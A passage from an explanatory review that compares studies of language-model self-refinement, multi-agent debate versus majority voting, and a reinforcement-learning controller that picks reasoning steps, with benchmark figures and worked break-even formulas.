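| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 20 | 38 | 34 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o, Game of 24 | 17.3 | 33 | 65 | 34 | 33.7 |
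| DeepSeek-R1, Game of 24 | 84.7 | 33 | 45 | 43 | 52.0 |

On the Game of 24, both models corrected a third of their wrong answers, and DeepSeek-R1 turned a smaller share of its right answers into wrong ones. Its score still fell 33 points because it started with many more right answers. Answer formatting may account for some of these losses. With a related method, in which the model checks its answer against a list of questions, o3-mini fell from 86.7% to exactly 0% on this task, which looks more like the result of unreadable answers than bad arithmetic.

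Low starting accuracy can also make refinement look better than it is. On Humanity's Last Exam, the four weaker models in Stav and colleagues' tests changed between 52% and 77% of their right answers to wrong ones. Their accuracy still rose by 2.5 to 7 percentage points, because they had started at 9.5% to 16.5% and had few right answers to lose. Answering the questions again from scratch might have raised their accuracy as much.

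To find out which tasks benefit, the researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 score each of the 23 BBEH tasks on how easily an answer can be verified and how much reasoning the task requires. The rank correlation between these scores and the average gain across the five models was 0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for amount of reasoning, where 1 means two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Logic puzzles about who lives in which house gained 16.2 points, while film recommendation, which scored low on both properties, lost 4.3.

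The two language-model judges mostly agreed, but they could make the same mistakes about what is easy to verify, and the study has no human ratings to compare them with. With only 23 tasks, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.65 runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.85, which is too wide to show that verifiability matters more than reasoning intensity. Averaging over models also strengthens the pattern. For Gemini 3 Pro alone, the correlation with verifiability was only 0.13.

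Part of the gain on the satisfiability puzzles may come from the wording of the second prompt rather than from having a draft to revise. Unlike the first prompt, it told the model to act as a strict verifier and go through the conditions one by one. A few lines of code can check these puzzles, so a system could also keep sampling until an answer passes.

### Noticing a mistake and fixing it

To review answers usefully, a model has to notice which ones are wrong and find better ones. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) examined both skills and compared five language models with human crowdworkers who got the same instructions. The three tasks were to estimate the rating, from 1 to 10, that went with each of 908 film reviews, to pick which of four explanations led to a given answer in 709 mathematics questions, and to answer 250 questions about the order of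 events. Each annotator answered once, then saw an earlier answer and could keep or change it.

People improved on all three tasks. Their average accuracy on the mathematics task rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, while the changes for the models ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.5. On the film ratings, the mean squared error of people's estimates fell from 2.43 to 2.00, but it rose for every model, including from 1.59 to 2.06 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

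The second prompt presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked whether to agree or disagree, which may lead to needless changes. When the researchers told the models to revise a rating only if they found a specific error, the harm shrank but didn't disappear.

As a control, Tao and colleagues had the models answer again without seeing their first answer. Over ten repeated runs of the mathematics task, four models did about as well as when they revised, and Claude did slightly better. They conclude that the models were producing new answers, with little real correction. One exception was the order-of-events questions, where Claude scored 54.8% with revision and 53.0% without it.

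On the mathematics task, the models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but the formula shows why this may not be enough to raise accuracy. Suppose a model with 80% accuracy changes 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. If a third of the changed wrong answers become right, the model gains 2 percentage points. It loses 4 points because every changed right answer becomes wrong, so its accuracy falls to 78%.

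To test the second skill separately, the researchers told the models whether each first answer was right or wrong, without revealing the correct option. A model that ruled out its first answer and guessed among the other three would repair 33.3% of its errors. DeepSeek-R1 repaired 41.3%, Claude 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%, but Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B repaired only about 17%. All five kept at least 97% of their right answers, so the signal helped the weaker models largely by keeping them from changing answers that were already right.

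Tao and colleagues argue that the failures occur because a model gets no new information from rereading its own work, so it can't reduce its uncertainty about the answer without an outside signal. This can't be the whole explanation, because the people in the study improved without an outside signal. A satisfiability puzzle also contains all the information needed to solve it, so a model that hasn't solved it needs more computation. However, only the models were tested in the control condition of simply answering again, so the people may have improved just because they had a second attempt.

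*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) also finds that a model's ability to detect its errors can differ from its ability to correct them. On a harder version of GSM8K, Claude detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 29%. In the same study, GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7%. The paper proposes that this is because stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. This is plausible, but a model with 94% accuracy makes about 30 errors on 500 problems, so the lower rate is based on about five corrections.

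Small models may not write useful critiques even when given the right answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters the correct answers to questions the models had gotten wrong. Each model wrote itself a hint that didn't give the answer away, then tried again. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, and longer hints were associated with smaller gains.

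### Feedback from outside the model

Tests on code help with both skills. They reduce $r$ towards zero because the system keeps any draft that passes, and their error messages raise $c$. Huang and colleagues recommend this kind of feedback, along with calculators, search engines and separately trained checkers. Systems that generate, verify and revise mathematical proofs follow the same principle.

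A separate checker makes mistakes too. Suppose it flags 70% of wrong drafts and 5% of right ones, and the model then repairs 40% of the flagged wrong drafts and spoils half of the flagged right ones. This gives $c = 0.28$ and $r = 0.025$, so refinement breaks even at an initial accuracy of about 92%. A model that starts at 80% accuracy gains 3.6 points, while one that starts at 95% loses about one point. As models improve, they need checkers with fewer false alarms.

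*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how much feedback matters on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes/no criteria. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and an answer passed only if it met every criterion. The researchers gave 34 models up to five turns.

Without feedback, the change in the models' scores from the first turn to the fifth ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 2.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest final score, 31.3%, up from 29.5%. When the models learned which criteria they had missed, most of the larger ones improved greatly, and Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 98.4%. That figure is weak evidence of independent problem-solving, because the feedback came from the grading checklist, which the researchers had mostly built from reference answers.

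In a more informative test, the model was given the whole checklist but not told which items it had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reached 75.8%, so it could evidently fix many faults once it had the grading criteria. But it got the checklist only after its first draft, so the test can't show how well it would have done with the checklist from the start. Huang and colleagues make a similar objection about weak first prompts.

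Lee and colleagues also followed DeepSeek-R1 from turn to turn. In the first revision it damaged about 6% of what had been correct, and in the second about 43%. The repair rate also rose, from 3% to 14%, but not nearly enough to make up for the damage. After the first turn, the model wrote about 70% less reasoning and used much of it to confirm that its previous answer was consistent.

### Why the studies disagree

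*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, covers 11 correction methods and seven question sets, with about 100 questions from each. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 86.5% to 91.7% on GSM8K, from 75.1% to 81.8% on MATH and from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA.

The GPQA gain is the largest but the least convincing, because the 18.6% baseline is well below the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-72B scored only 9.85% in this setup, whereas Hao and colleagues got 36.60% from a much smaller model in the same family. A likely reason is that many first replies contained no answer the grader could use, and the extra call supplied one. On GSM8K the baseline looks sound, but a single chain of thought scored 92.0%, slightly more than Self-Refine.

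CorrectBench supports the case for outside feedback. Reflexion, in which a model writes notes on its failed attempts and tries again, lost 18.8 points on GSM8K without tools and gained 3.4 with them. The scores aren't very stable, though. On MATH, Reflexion without tools scored 10.1 points below the baseline in the main results but 4.3 points above it in a separate cost analysis of 150 problems.

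Tie and colleagues also report the two rates directly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet using Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions that check its draft. On three difficult question sets combined, the model repaired 40.8% of its wrong answers and damaged 7.5% of its right ones, so it would break even at a starting accuracy of 84%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the model that lost accuracy on Tao and colleagues' mathematics task, where it started at 82.9%. The two studies used different questions and prompts, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the task from that of the protocol.

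The protocol probably accounts for the GPQA gain in CorrectBench and for part of the harm to film ratings. The task seems to matter too, since Claude Haiku 4.5's damage rate was 0% on satisfiability puzzles and 38% on BBEH, but the prompts also differed. A cleaner experiment would run the same review prompts on every task and report $c$ and $r$ for each.

Results for newer models are mixed. Tao and colleagues found small losses for GPT-5-mini, from 96.8% to 96.4%, and for GPT-5.2, from 84.2% to 83.1%, but Gemini 3 Pro gained about a point on BBEH in Stav and colleagues' tests. Strong models have few errors left to fix on these benchmarks, so even a low damage rate can cancel the benefit.

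Neither Stav and colleagues nor Tie and colleagues compared refinement with voting. Huang and colleagues tested both on GSM8K. GPT-3.5 scored 74.7% after two rounds of review, which took five model calls. A different version of GPT-3.5 scored 82.5% with a vote over three independent answers.

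## How debate works and what it adds to voting

In refinement, a model reads its own draft, while in multi-agent debate it also reads answers from other copies of itself or other models, which may expose a mistake it would have missed. But debate produces several answers, and taking the most common one can raise accuracy without any discussion. Researchers therefore have to compare debate with a plain vote to measure what the discussion adds.

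### Two ways to run a debate

A common version of Du and colleagues' protocol uses three copies of a model and three rounds. In the first round, each copy answers independently. In the second and third, each copy receives the others' latest answers and reasoning, and keeps or changes its own answer. The code then takes the most common final answer.

Three copies of a model debating for three rounds produce nine answers. In each round after the first, every copy also reads the other two copies' answers, which adds six readings per round. Ten copies would add 90 readings per round.

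*Encouraging Divergent Thinking* (Liang et al.) uses two opposed sides and a judge to try to stop models from settling on one solution too early. There is no vote, so the result depends on the judge. A debater that must disagree will also argue against correct answers, and may persuade a weak judge.

*When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (Parmar, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) includes early results for debate that looked strong. It lists gains of 14.8 points on arithmetic, 8.0 on GSM8K and 15.9 on the validity of chess moves for Du and colleagues, and 1.7 points on COMET, an automatic score for translations, for Liang and colleagues. These results come from 2023 models, and Du and colleagues' gains include any improvement from voting. When Huang and colleagues compared debate with self-consistency on GSM8K, using nine responses for each, self-consistency scored about five points higher.

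### What a vote adds

Suppose a question has two options, and each voter independently picks the right one with probability $p$. With an odd number $n$ of voters, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If $p$ is 60%, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three voters and 73% with nine. If $p$ is 40%, a majority vote with nine voters is right only 27% of the time.

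Voting can lower accuracy even when a model is right 60% of the time on average. A model might be right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Nine votes then raise accuracy to almost 100% on the first half but lower it to about 10% on the other, so overall accuracy falls to 55%. Voting favors the answer the model gives most often, even when that answer is wrong. Debate could help in those cases if a copy with the right answer can persuade the others.

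Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of voting from that of discussion by taking a vote before any discussion and comparing it with the result afterwards. They ran five copies of a model on seven tests. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% with a single answer and 76.9% with a vote over five. The best of nine debate setups reached 73.8%, although it used more model calls than the vote. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 62.0% with a single answer, 72.4% with a vote and 69.9% with its best debate setup.

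Debate sometimes did worse than a single answer. On simple arithmetic, a single Qwen answer was right 81% of the time, and a vote among copies of the model before any discussion was right 99% of the time. After two rounds in which every copy read the others' answers, the vote was right 76% of the time, and after five rounds it was right 67% of the time.

### Why discussion may add nothing on average

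Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each copy's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. A copy with 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. After each round, each copy adds one count for every answer it has seen, including its own.

With three such copies, the first round can go four ways:

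| Right answers in round one | How often this happens | Chance that a copy is right in round two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 |

Weighting the last column by the middle one gives 60%, exactly where the copies started. A lucky first round strengthens belief in the right answer and an unlucky one weakens it, and the two effects cancel out. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. If $p_t$ is a copy's belief in the right answer after round $t$, then

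$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_t \mid \text{earlier rounds}\,] = p_{t-1}.$$

Debate can make the final vote slightly less accurate. In this example, accuracy falls from 64.8% in round one to 64.2% in round two, because copies that have read the same answers are more likely to make the same mistake. Using the extra calls for more independent voters would have raised accuracy towards 73%.

This result depends on the strong assumptions that the copies start with the same beliefs and count answers without weighing the arguments behind them, so a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. Discussion can raise the average copy's accuracy if the copies can recognise a sound argument, or if one of them has looked up a fact or run a test, but can lower it if wrong answers sound more convincing. The drop on arithmetic suggests that something like this happened there, since the theory predicts no change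 in average accuracy. Choi and colleagues also found that debate improved when they changed the procedure to give correct responses more influence.

Real copies may also follow the majority more closely than in this model. If all three switch to the most common answer, each copy's accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, but the vote gives the same result as before. There are also 1.5 times as many helpful switches as harmful ones, even though no copy has evaluated an argument. Counting how many copies corrected themselves is therefore not enough to show that debate beats voting.

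*Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) models the probability that a copy gives the right answer after reading $N_e$ wrong ones as $e^{-\alpha N_e}$, where a larger $\alpha$ means that wrong answers mislead the copy more. If three copies are each right 60% of the time, their vote is right about 65% of the time without discussion. After one exchange, the vote is right about 76% of the time if each wrong answer cuts a copy's chance of being right by 26% ($\alpha = 0.3$), but only about 60% of the time if each one cuts it by 39% ($\alpha = 0.5$). The formula overstates the benefit of debate, because it assumes that a copy that has read no wrong answers is always right.

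Tian and colleagues therefore have the copies evaluate the previous round's answers and hide those that seem wrong before the next round. This generally beat ordinary debate in their tests, but it still requires a model to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is also what makes refinement difficult.

### Debate against nine votes

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran the broadest of these comparisons, with 23 open-weight models of 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Debate used three copies and three rounds, and the control was a vote over nine independent answers. The tests included MMLU, a set of four-option academic questions. Average accuracy was as follows:

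| Test | One answer (%) | Debate (%) | Nine votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.1 | 54.3 | 54.9 |

On GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, where the models had room to improve, debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points. It didn't clearly beat voting over nine answers on any test, and it scored 2.3 points lower than voting on CommonsenseQA. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because each copy of the model repeatedly took the other copies' answers as input.

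Copies of a model corrected each other during debate. They changed wrong answers to right ones about twice as often as the reverse, although simply following the majority could produce a similar ratio. In a test with mixed teams, average accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then barely changed through five rounds.

Part of the gain over a single answer probably comes from weak baselines. Llama 3.2 3B scored 17% on MMLU with a single answer, below the 25% expected from guessing, and 49% with debate. This model also gained 32 points on GSM8K, which accounts for 1.4 points of the 3.3-point average gain. Some of its single answers may have been in a format the grader couldn't read.

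Two technical problems distorted earlier versions of these results. Long debates overflowed some models' context windows (the most text a model can take in), so the copies returned empty answers. This made debate look 1.8 points worse than voting in one comparison, and the gap almost disappeared when Ferreira and colleagues enlarged the windows. On GPQA, a limit on reasoning length hurt voting more than debate, which gave debate a 3.2-point lead. With the limit corrected, debate was 0.6 points behind.

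The three Qwen3.5 models are an exception to the overall result. Debate beat nine votes in eight of their nine comparisons on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, however, the models scored two or three points lower with nine votes than with a single answer, which is odd for voting and could point to another technical problem. With 100 questions per test, some of the differences may also be noise.

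Other equal-budget evidence is mixed. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) cites work by Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) in which debate or aggregation did better at some budgets and self-consistency did better at others. The best method may therefore depend on the compute budget, which a single comparison at nine answers can't test.

### Conformity

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested whether copies of a model do better by reading each other's answers than by revising alone. In the debate condition, ten copies read each other's answers for two more rounds after the first. In the self-correction condition, each copy revised its answer alone, and the ten then voted. The tests were GSM-Hard (a version of GSM8K with larger and less familiar numbers) and a selection of difficult MMLU subjects.

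Debate scored lower than self-correction for all three models on both tests. Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.8% with debate and 61.0% with self-correction on GSM-Hard, and 60.7% and 66.7% on the MMLU questions. The differences for Llama 3.1 8B were small enough to be due to chance. Debate always used more than twice as many tokens as self-correction, and up to 3.4 times as many. The study didn't test a plain vote over the same number of answers, so it doesn't show that revising alone beats voting.

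The largest loss, from 48.3% to 20.7% for Ministral 3 8B on GSM-Hard, is probably exaggerated, because a 350-token limit on replies may have cut off many answers during debate. The same limit made 82% of this model's replies unusable in a trial on the MMLU questions, so the researchers raised it to 1,024 tokens there but kept it at 350 on GSM-Hard.

In another condition, the copies read solutions to unrelated problems. Qwen scored 63.2% on GSM-Hard this way, higher than when it read other solutions to the same problem. The unrelated solutions may have shown useful calculation steps, but the relevant ones don't seem to have added much.

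On the MMLU questions, 90.1% of the Qwen copies agreed on an answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after self-correction, though they were right less often. In 85.5% of cases, a copy adopted the most common answer from the previous round. The majority is often right, but following it leaves fewer independent answers for the final vote. Showing each copy only two others didn't help much, since copies still adopted the most common answer 77.2% of the time.

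The copies' stated confidence was also a poor guide to which of them was right. It averaged 95%, although they were right only 60% of the time, and it was just 1.4 percentage points higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

Debate can be measured by the same repair and damage rates as refinement. On the MMLU questions, Qwen repaired 18.9% of its wrong answers and damaged 12.9% of its right ones after reading its peers' answers, for a break-even point of 59%. Llama's rates were 15.8% and 21.4%, for a break-even point of 42%. The average copy's final accuracy was 59.9% for Qwen and 43.8% for Llama, close to the break-even points, so more rounds at the same rates would have changed little.

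Qian found almost the opposite problem in newer models, which rarely changed their answers. Groups of two or three models, including GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, debated 50 opinion questions from international surveys. Instructions to be friendly or hostile greatly changed how much agreement the models reported, but they still finished with the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. A model switched options in 7.7% of cases when the other model had secret instructions to oppose it, compared with 6.4% when the other model had no such instructions.

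The two results don't necessarily conflict. Survey questions have no right answer to converge on, and many of the models agreed from the start, so there was little reason for their answers to change. Qian suggests that debaters need different information, documents or tools, because models that share the same context seldom add anything new to the debate. The study didn't test this or measure accuracy.

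### Mixed teams and assigned personas

If copies of one model make the same mistakes, a team of different models might do better. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and found that debate scored 1.04 points lower on average than a vote over nine answers from the same three models. Debate scored 0.44 points higher than the vote when all three models were strong, and 2.87 points lower in teams of one mid-level and two weak models.

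On knowledge questions, some teams that mixed weak and mid-level models beat their best member by at least 10 points. In those cases, debate added 13.5 points on average, but a vote by the same models added 16.4. The benefit came from having different models answer, and the discussion slightly reduced it. Debate clearly beat voting in only one of 20 combinations of team type and test, which is weak evidence that it has an advantage. In that combination, debate scored 2.8 points higher than voting on MMLU, with teams that used four models and included the weakest twice.

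Giving copies of the same model different personas, such as a "Zen master communicating in koans", made debate less accurate. The largest drops, 4.3 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA, came from three nearly identical personas rather than from very different ones. Playing any role seems to make small models less accurate, and similar roles may also push all the copies towards the same errors. Varying the temperature between samples made no measurable difference to a vote.

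### When a critic can check the answer

The strongest result favoring debate over voting comes from data cleaning. Parmar and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet to look for errors in 100 tables. A generator agent listed suspected errors, a separate critic agent checked the list against the table and raised objections, and the generator revised the list. This repeated for up to three rounds. The setup is close to refinement with feedback from a second model.

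The main score was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cells that are real errors) and recall (the share of real errors that the system flags).

| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall | Tokens per table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.191 | 0.279 | 0.172 | 4,539 |
| Vote over three answers | 0.178 | 0.291 | 0.149 | 7,485 |
| Vote over five answers | 0.176 | 0.268 | 0.158 | 12,519 |
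| Debate | 0.465 | 0.685 | 0.441 | 28,558 |

Debate used more than twice as many tokens as five votes, so the two methods weren't compared at equal compute. But going from three votes to five didn't help, and a few more probably wouldn't have closed the gap. The samples tended to miss the same cells, and when only one sample found an error, the others outvoted it.

Parmar and colleagues attribute the gain to the critic, which could look up each flagged cell and reject false alarms. That explains the higher precision, but removing false alarms can't raise recall, so the revised lists must also have included real errors that were missing from the first. The study didn't test whether the same model would have found them by reviewing its own list.

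Results for other models were weaker. Debate raised F1 by only about 0.075 for Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 0.078 to 0.388 with debate, but its single answers were unreadable for 87 of the 100 tables. Stricter formatting instructions raised its single-answer score to 0.374 and left debate with almost no advantage.

The researchers propose a condition for when debate helps. Let $p_g$ be the share of items the generator gets right, $p_c$ the chance that the critic judges an item correctly, and $p_r$ the chance that the generator fixes an error once the critic has caught it. Debate should help if

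$$(1-p_g)\,p_c\,p_r > p_g\,(1-p_c).$$

This is the break-even condition for refinement, with a repair rate of $p_c p_r$ and a damage rate of $1-p_c$. If the critic is right 80% of the time and the generator fixes half the errors the critic catches, debate helps only if the generator's initial accuracy is below 67%.

Whether debate helps depends less on a task's form than on whether a critic can check each item. Debate raised F1 from 0.206 to 0.467 when the model had to supply corrected values, because the critic could compare each value with the table. When the task was to fill in missing values, the table didn't contain the answer, and accuracy fell from 76% to 64%. That drop was measured on only 50 questions and isn't statistically significant, but all six versions of the critic prompt also lowered accuracy in a test with 200 questions.

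Parmar and colleagues report that the condition correctly predicts their own results and never wrongly predicts a benefit across 19 published comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it seems because they mostly rated the critic's accuracy as "high" or "low" based on the task instead of measuring it, and several of the predicted effects are close to zero. The published comparisons also include the early gains reported by Du and colleagues, which don't show that debate beats voting.

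Debate also did worse at planning how to clean a table, where the score was the share of steps that referred to existing columns. The score fell for all four models, from 0.912 to 0.785 for Qwen3 and from 0.871 to 0.855 for Claude, though none of these drops was significant on its own. In Claude's transcripts, the generator accepted 95% of the critic's objections, and about half of the steps it added in response addressed problems that didn't exist, which may explain the lower scores.

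Letting the critic run code on the table removed the loss. Claude's score rose from 0.814 to 0.867 when the generator also had to ignore objections that cited no evidence from the data. A single agent with the same code tool but no such rule scored 0.801. Without the rule, the system with a separate critic scored 0.817, only slightly more. The researchers nonetheless conclude that a separate critic is essential.

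### Choosing which questions to debate

If debate helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could use it only where it helps. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) compared a direct answer, a vote over three answers, and a moderated debate between two agents. They tested two models with about 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Each method could generate at most 960 tokens per question.

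Debate was the best method in only one of the four cases, when Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.7% on MuSiQue with debate and 40.3% with voting. The three votes together typically contained 26 tokens, too few for any written reasoning, while a debate contained 518, so the gain may come from writing out the reasoning. On GSM8K, where each debater's opening answer was limited to 192 tokens, Llama scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with voting.

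If a system could choose the right answer whenever any method produced one, Llama would score 57.7% on MuSiQue, 14 points above debate alone. A real system could not achieve all of this gain, because some of it comes from answers that are right by luck. Running the same method three times and keeping any right answer would also raise the score, for the same reason.

Disagreement among the three votes partly indicated when debate would help. When all three differed, debate corrected 16 of Llama's wrong answers and made only 2 correct answers wrong. When all three agreed, it corrected 17 and made 18 wrong. Debating only when all three differed raised accuracy over the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but both gains could be due to chance.

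The rule misses most of the questions on which debate helps. Of the 47 answers that debate corrected for Llama, 31 were to questions where at least two votes agreed. Hu and colleagues tried to find such cases by asking Llama for one reason its unanimous answer might be wrong, and then whether to change it. Llama changed all 127 answers, including the 66 that were right. Asking for an objection first may have encouraged this, but the responses could not be used to identify which questions needed a debate.

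## Choosing the next step with a trained controller

Hu and colleagues tried to decide once per question whether a debate was worth having. RL-of-Thoughts, the system by Hao and colleagues from the garden example, makes this kind of choice several times within one question. Its controller, a small neural network separate from the language model, picks the next type of step.

### One turn of the loop

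At the start of each turn, the language model scores its own partial solution on seven aspects. For correctness, it judges whether the latest step follows from the problem, is clear enough to build on, and has the right arithmetic. For complexity, it judges whether hard reasoning remains and whether there are several ways to continue. For completeness, it judges whether the answer is close and whether the step has all the information it needs.

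The controller takes these seven scores and picks one of five steps: Reason one step, Decompose, Debate, Refine or Terminate. The language model carries out the step, the code adds the result to the solution, and the next turn begins. Terminate makes the model write its final answer. The system runs the whole process three times per question and returns the most common answer.

A few fixed rules override the controller. If it picks Refine first, the code switches to Reason one step, because there is nothing to refine yet. Once an answer appears, the controller can only choose Terminate. The system stops after five steps regardless.

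The controller's only input is the model's seven self-assessment scores, so it cannot distinguish a geometry question from a question about Aristotle if their scores are the same. It can adapt to the task only as far as those scores reflect the task.

The paper is inconsistent about the scores. The main text gives a range of 1 to 3. The prompt uses 1 for false, 2 for unsure and 3 for true, and adds 0 for aspects that don't apply. An appendix describes each score as a yes/no judgment and argues that this makes the scores more reliable. With yes/no scores, the controller could receive only $2^7 = 128$ different inputs, so a table of 640 numbers could hold a value for every combination of input and step, compared with the controller's 2,566 parameters. With four possible scores per aspect, it could receive $4^7 = 16{,}384$ different inputs.

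### How the controller learns

Hao and colleagues treat the task as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices. At turn $t$ the controller is in a state $s_t$ (the seven scores), takes an action $a_t$ (a type of step) and receives a reward $r_t$. In a Markov decision process, the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Seven scores can't hold all the relevant information in a page of algebra, so the description is only approximate.

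The reward comes from a process reward model, a trained model that scores the quality of intermediate reasoning steps. The controller tries to collect a large return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

The discount $\gamma$ is 0.9 here. If three steps score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the return is $0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.81 \times 0.9 \approx 1.96$.

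To choose well, the controller needs an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and chooses well afterwards. The basic Q-learning rule improves this estimate after every step:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \eta\,\bigl[\,r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t)\,\bigr].$$

Suppose the controller expected a return of 1.5 from Refine. The step earns 0.8, and the best action in the new state has an estimated return of 1.0. The new target is $0.8 + 0.9 \times 1.0 = 1.7$, so the estimate for Refine moves part of the way from 1.5 to 1.7, with the learning rate $\eta$ setting how far. RL-of-Thoughts uses a variant in which one copy of the network picks the best next action and a second copy, updated less often, estimates its value. This counters the basic rule's tendency to overestimate.

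The controller trained on 3,000 attempts at MATH problems, with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct doing the reasoning. The attempts used only the 1,736 of 7,500 training problems that this model got wrong when asked directly. The controller picked steps at random at first, then gradually began to follow its own estimates. The language model didn't change, and the finished system runs without the process reward model.

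As the paper describes it, the reward contains no bonus for a correct final answer. Every step earns a positive score, so longer solutions tend to earn more. Five steps that each score 0.8 give a return of 3.28, while two such steps give 1.52. The controller may learn to keep going when it could stop, though it can take at most five steps.

The correlation between step scores and a correct final answer is also weak, averaging 0.22 on MATH and 0.19 on StrategyQA. Even so, with Qwen2.5-7B, the controller averaged 72.2% across GSM8K, GPQA and StrategyQA when trained on step scores, compared with 69.1% when trained on outcome scores. A stronger process reward model raised the average slightly, to 72.8%.

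### The area problem

Hao and colleagues illustrate the system with a MATH problem that asks for the area of the region where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le -|x| + 3$. The region is a square with corners at $(0,0)$, $(1.5, 1.5)$, $(0,3)$ and $(-1.5, 1.5)$. An ordinary chain of thought found the corners and cut the square into two triangles, but used a base of 1.5 instead of 3 for each triangle, so its answer of 2.25 was half the true area.

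RL-of-Thoughts began with Reason one step, in which the model also found where the lines cross. The controller then picked Refine, and the model confirmed its work so far and added that the region was a rhombus. The controller picked Debate next, and the model proposed using the formula for the area of a rhombus, integrating between the two curves, or dividing the region into triangles. The model chose the formula. Both diagonals are 3 units long, so the area is $3 \times 3 / 2 = 4.5$.

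The example shows how the steps fit together, but it's weak evidence that they were needed. The refine step corrected nothing and introduced a small mistake by placing the centre of the diamond at the origin, though this didn't affect the area. Dividing the region into triangles would also have worked with the right base, and a second ordinary chain of thought might have got the answer too.

### Two failures and the quality of the scores

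In one failure, the task was to find the values of $p$, $q$ and $r$ that make $x^9 + px^6 + qx^3 + r$ divisible by $x^3 - 3x^2 + 4x - 1$. The model derived $3q = 24p - 36$. This is wrong because the correct values, $p = 6$ and $q = 31$, make the left side 93 and the right side 108. But the model scored the step as correct, so the controller chose Debate instead of Refine, and the solution continued from the false equation.

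In the other failure, the controller chose badly even though the scores were right. The model had correctly found that a sum of cosines equals $-1/2$ and had scored the step as correct. The controller should have left the step alone but picked Refine, and the model replaced the correct result with a false identity.

The researchers checked 100 of the model's self-evaluations by hand and found 82 accurate. This figure doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms. If about 82% of the steps were correct, a model that approved every step would be just as accurate but would never trigger a useful refinement.

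They also deliberately corrupted the scores. Qwen2.5-7B's average across the three tests fell from 72.2% to 69.1% with 30% noise, 65.0% with 50% noise and 61.1% with random scores. The controller evidently uses the scores. A direct answer scored 63.9%, so badly chosen steps can be worse than none. Most of the loss at 30% noise came from StrategyQA, which dropped from 79.0% to 71.3%, while GPQA lost less than a point.

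The paper describes 50% noise as flipping half of the yes/no scores. If the code randomly chooses which scores to flip, the resulting scores contain almost no information, and the result should be close to the result with random scores. The four-point difference may be due to chance, or the random scores may have included combinations that were rare in the controller's training.

### Is the trained controller better than simpler choices?

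Hao and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the next step, again with Qwen2.5-7B. One followed the fixed order Decompose, Reason one step, Refine. Another used a supervised controller, which learned to predict the outcome of each step from 20,000 examples in which steps were chosen at random.

| How the system chooses | GSM8K | GPQA | StrategyQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no steps | 91.6 | 31.3 | 68.9 | 63.9 |
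| Always Refine | 87.7 | 32.4 | 72.3 | 64.1 |
| Always Debate | 90.0 | 33.0 | 72.1 | 65.0 |
| Fixed order | 88.4 | 36.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 |
| Supervised controller | 89.8 | 36.8 | 70.3 | 65.7 |
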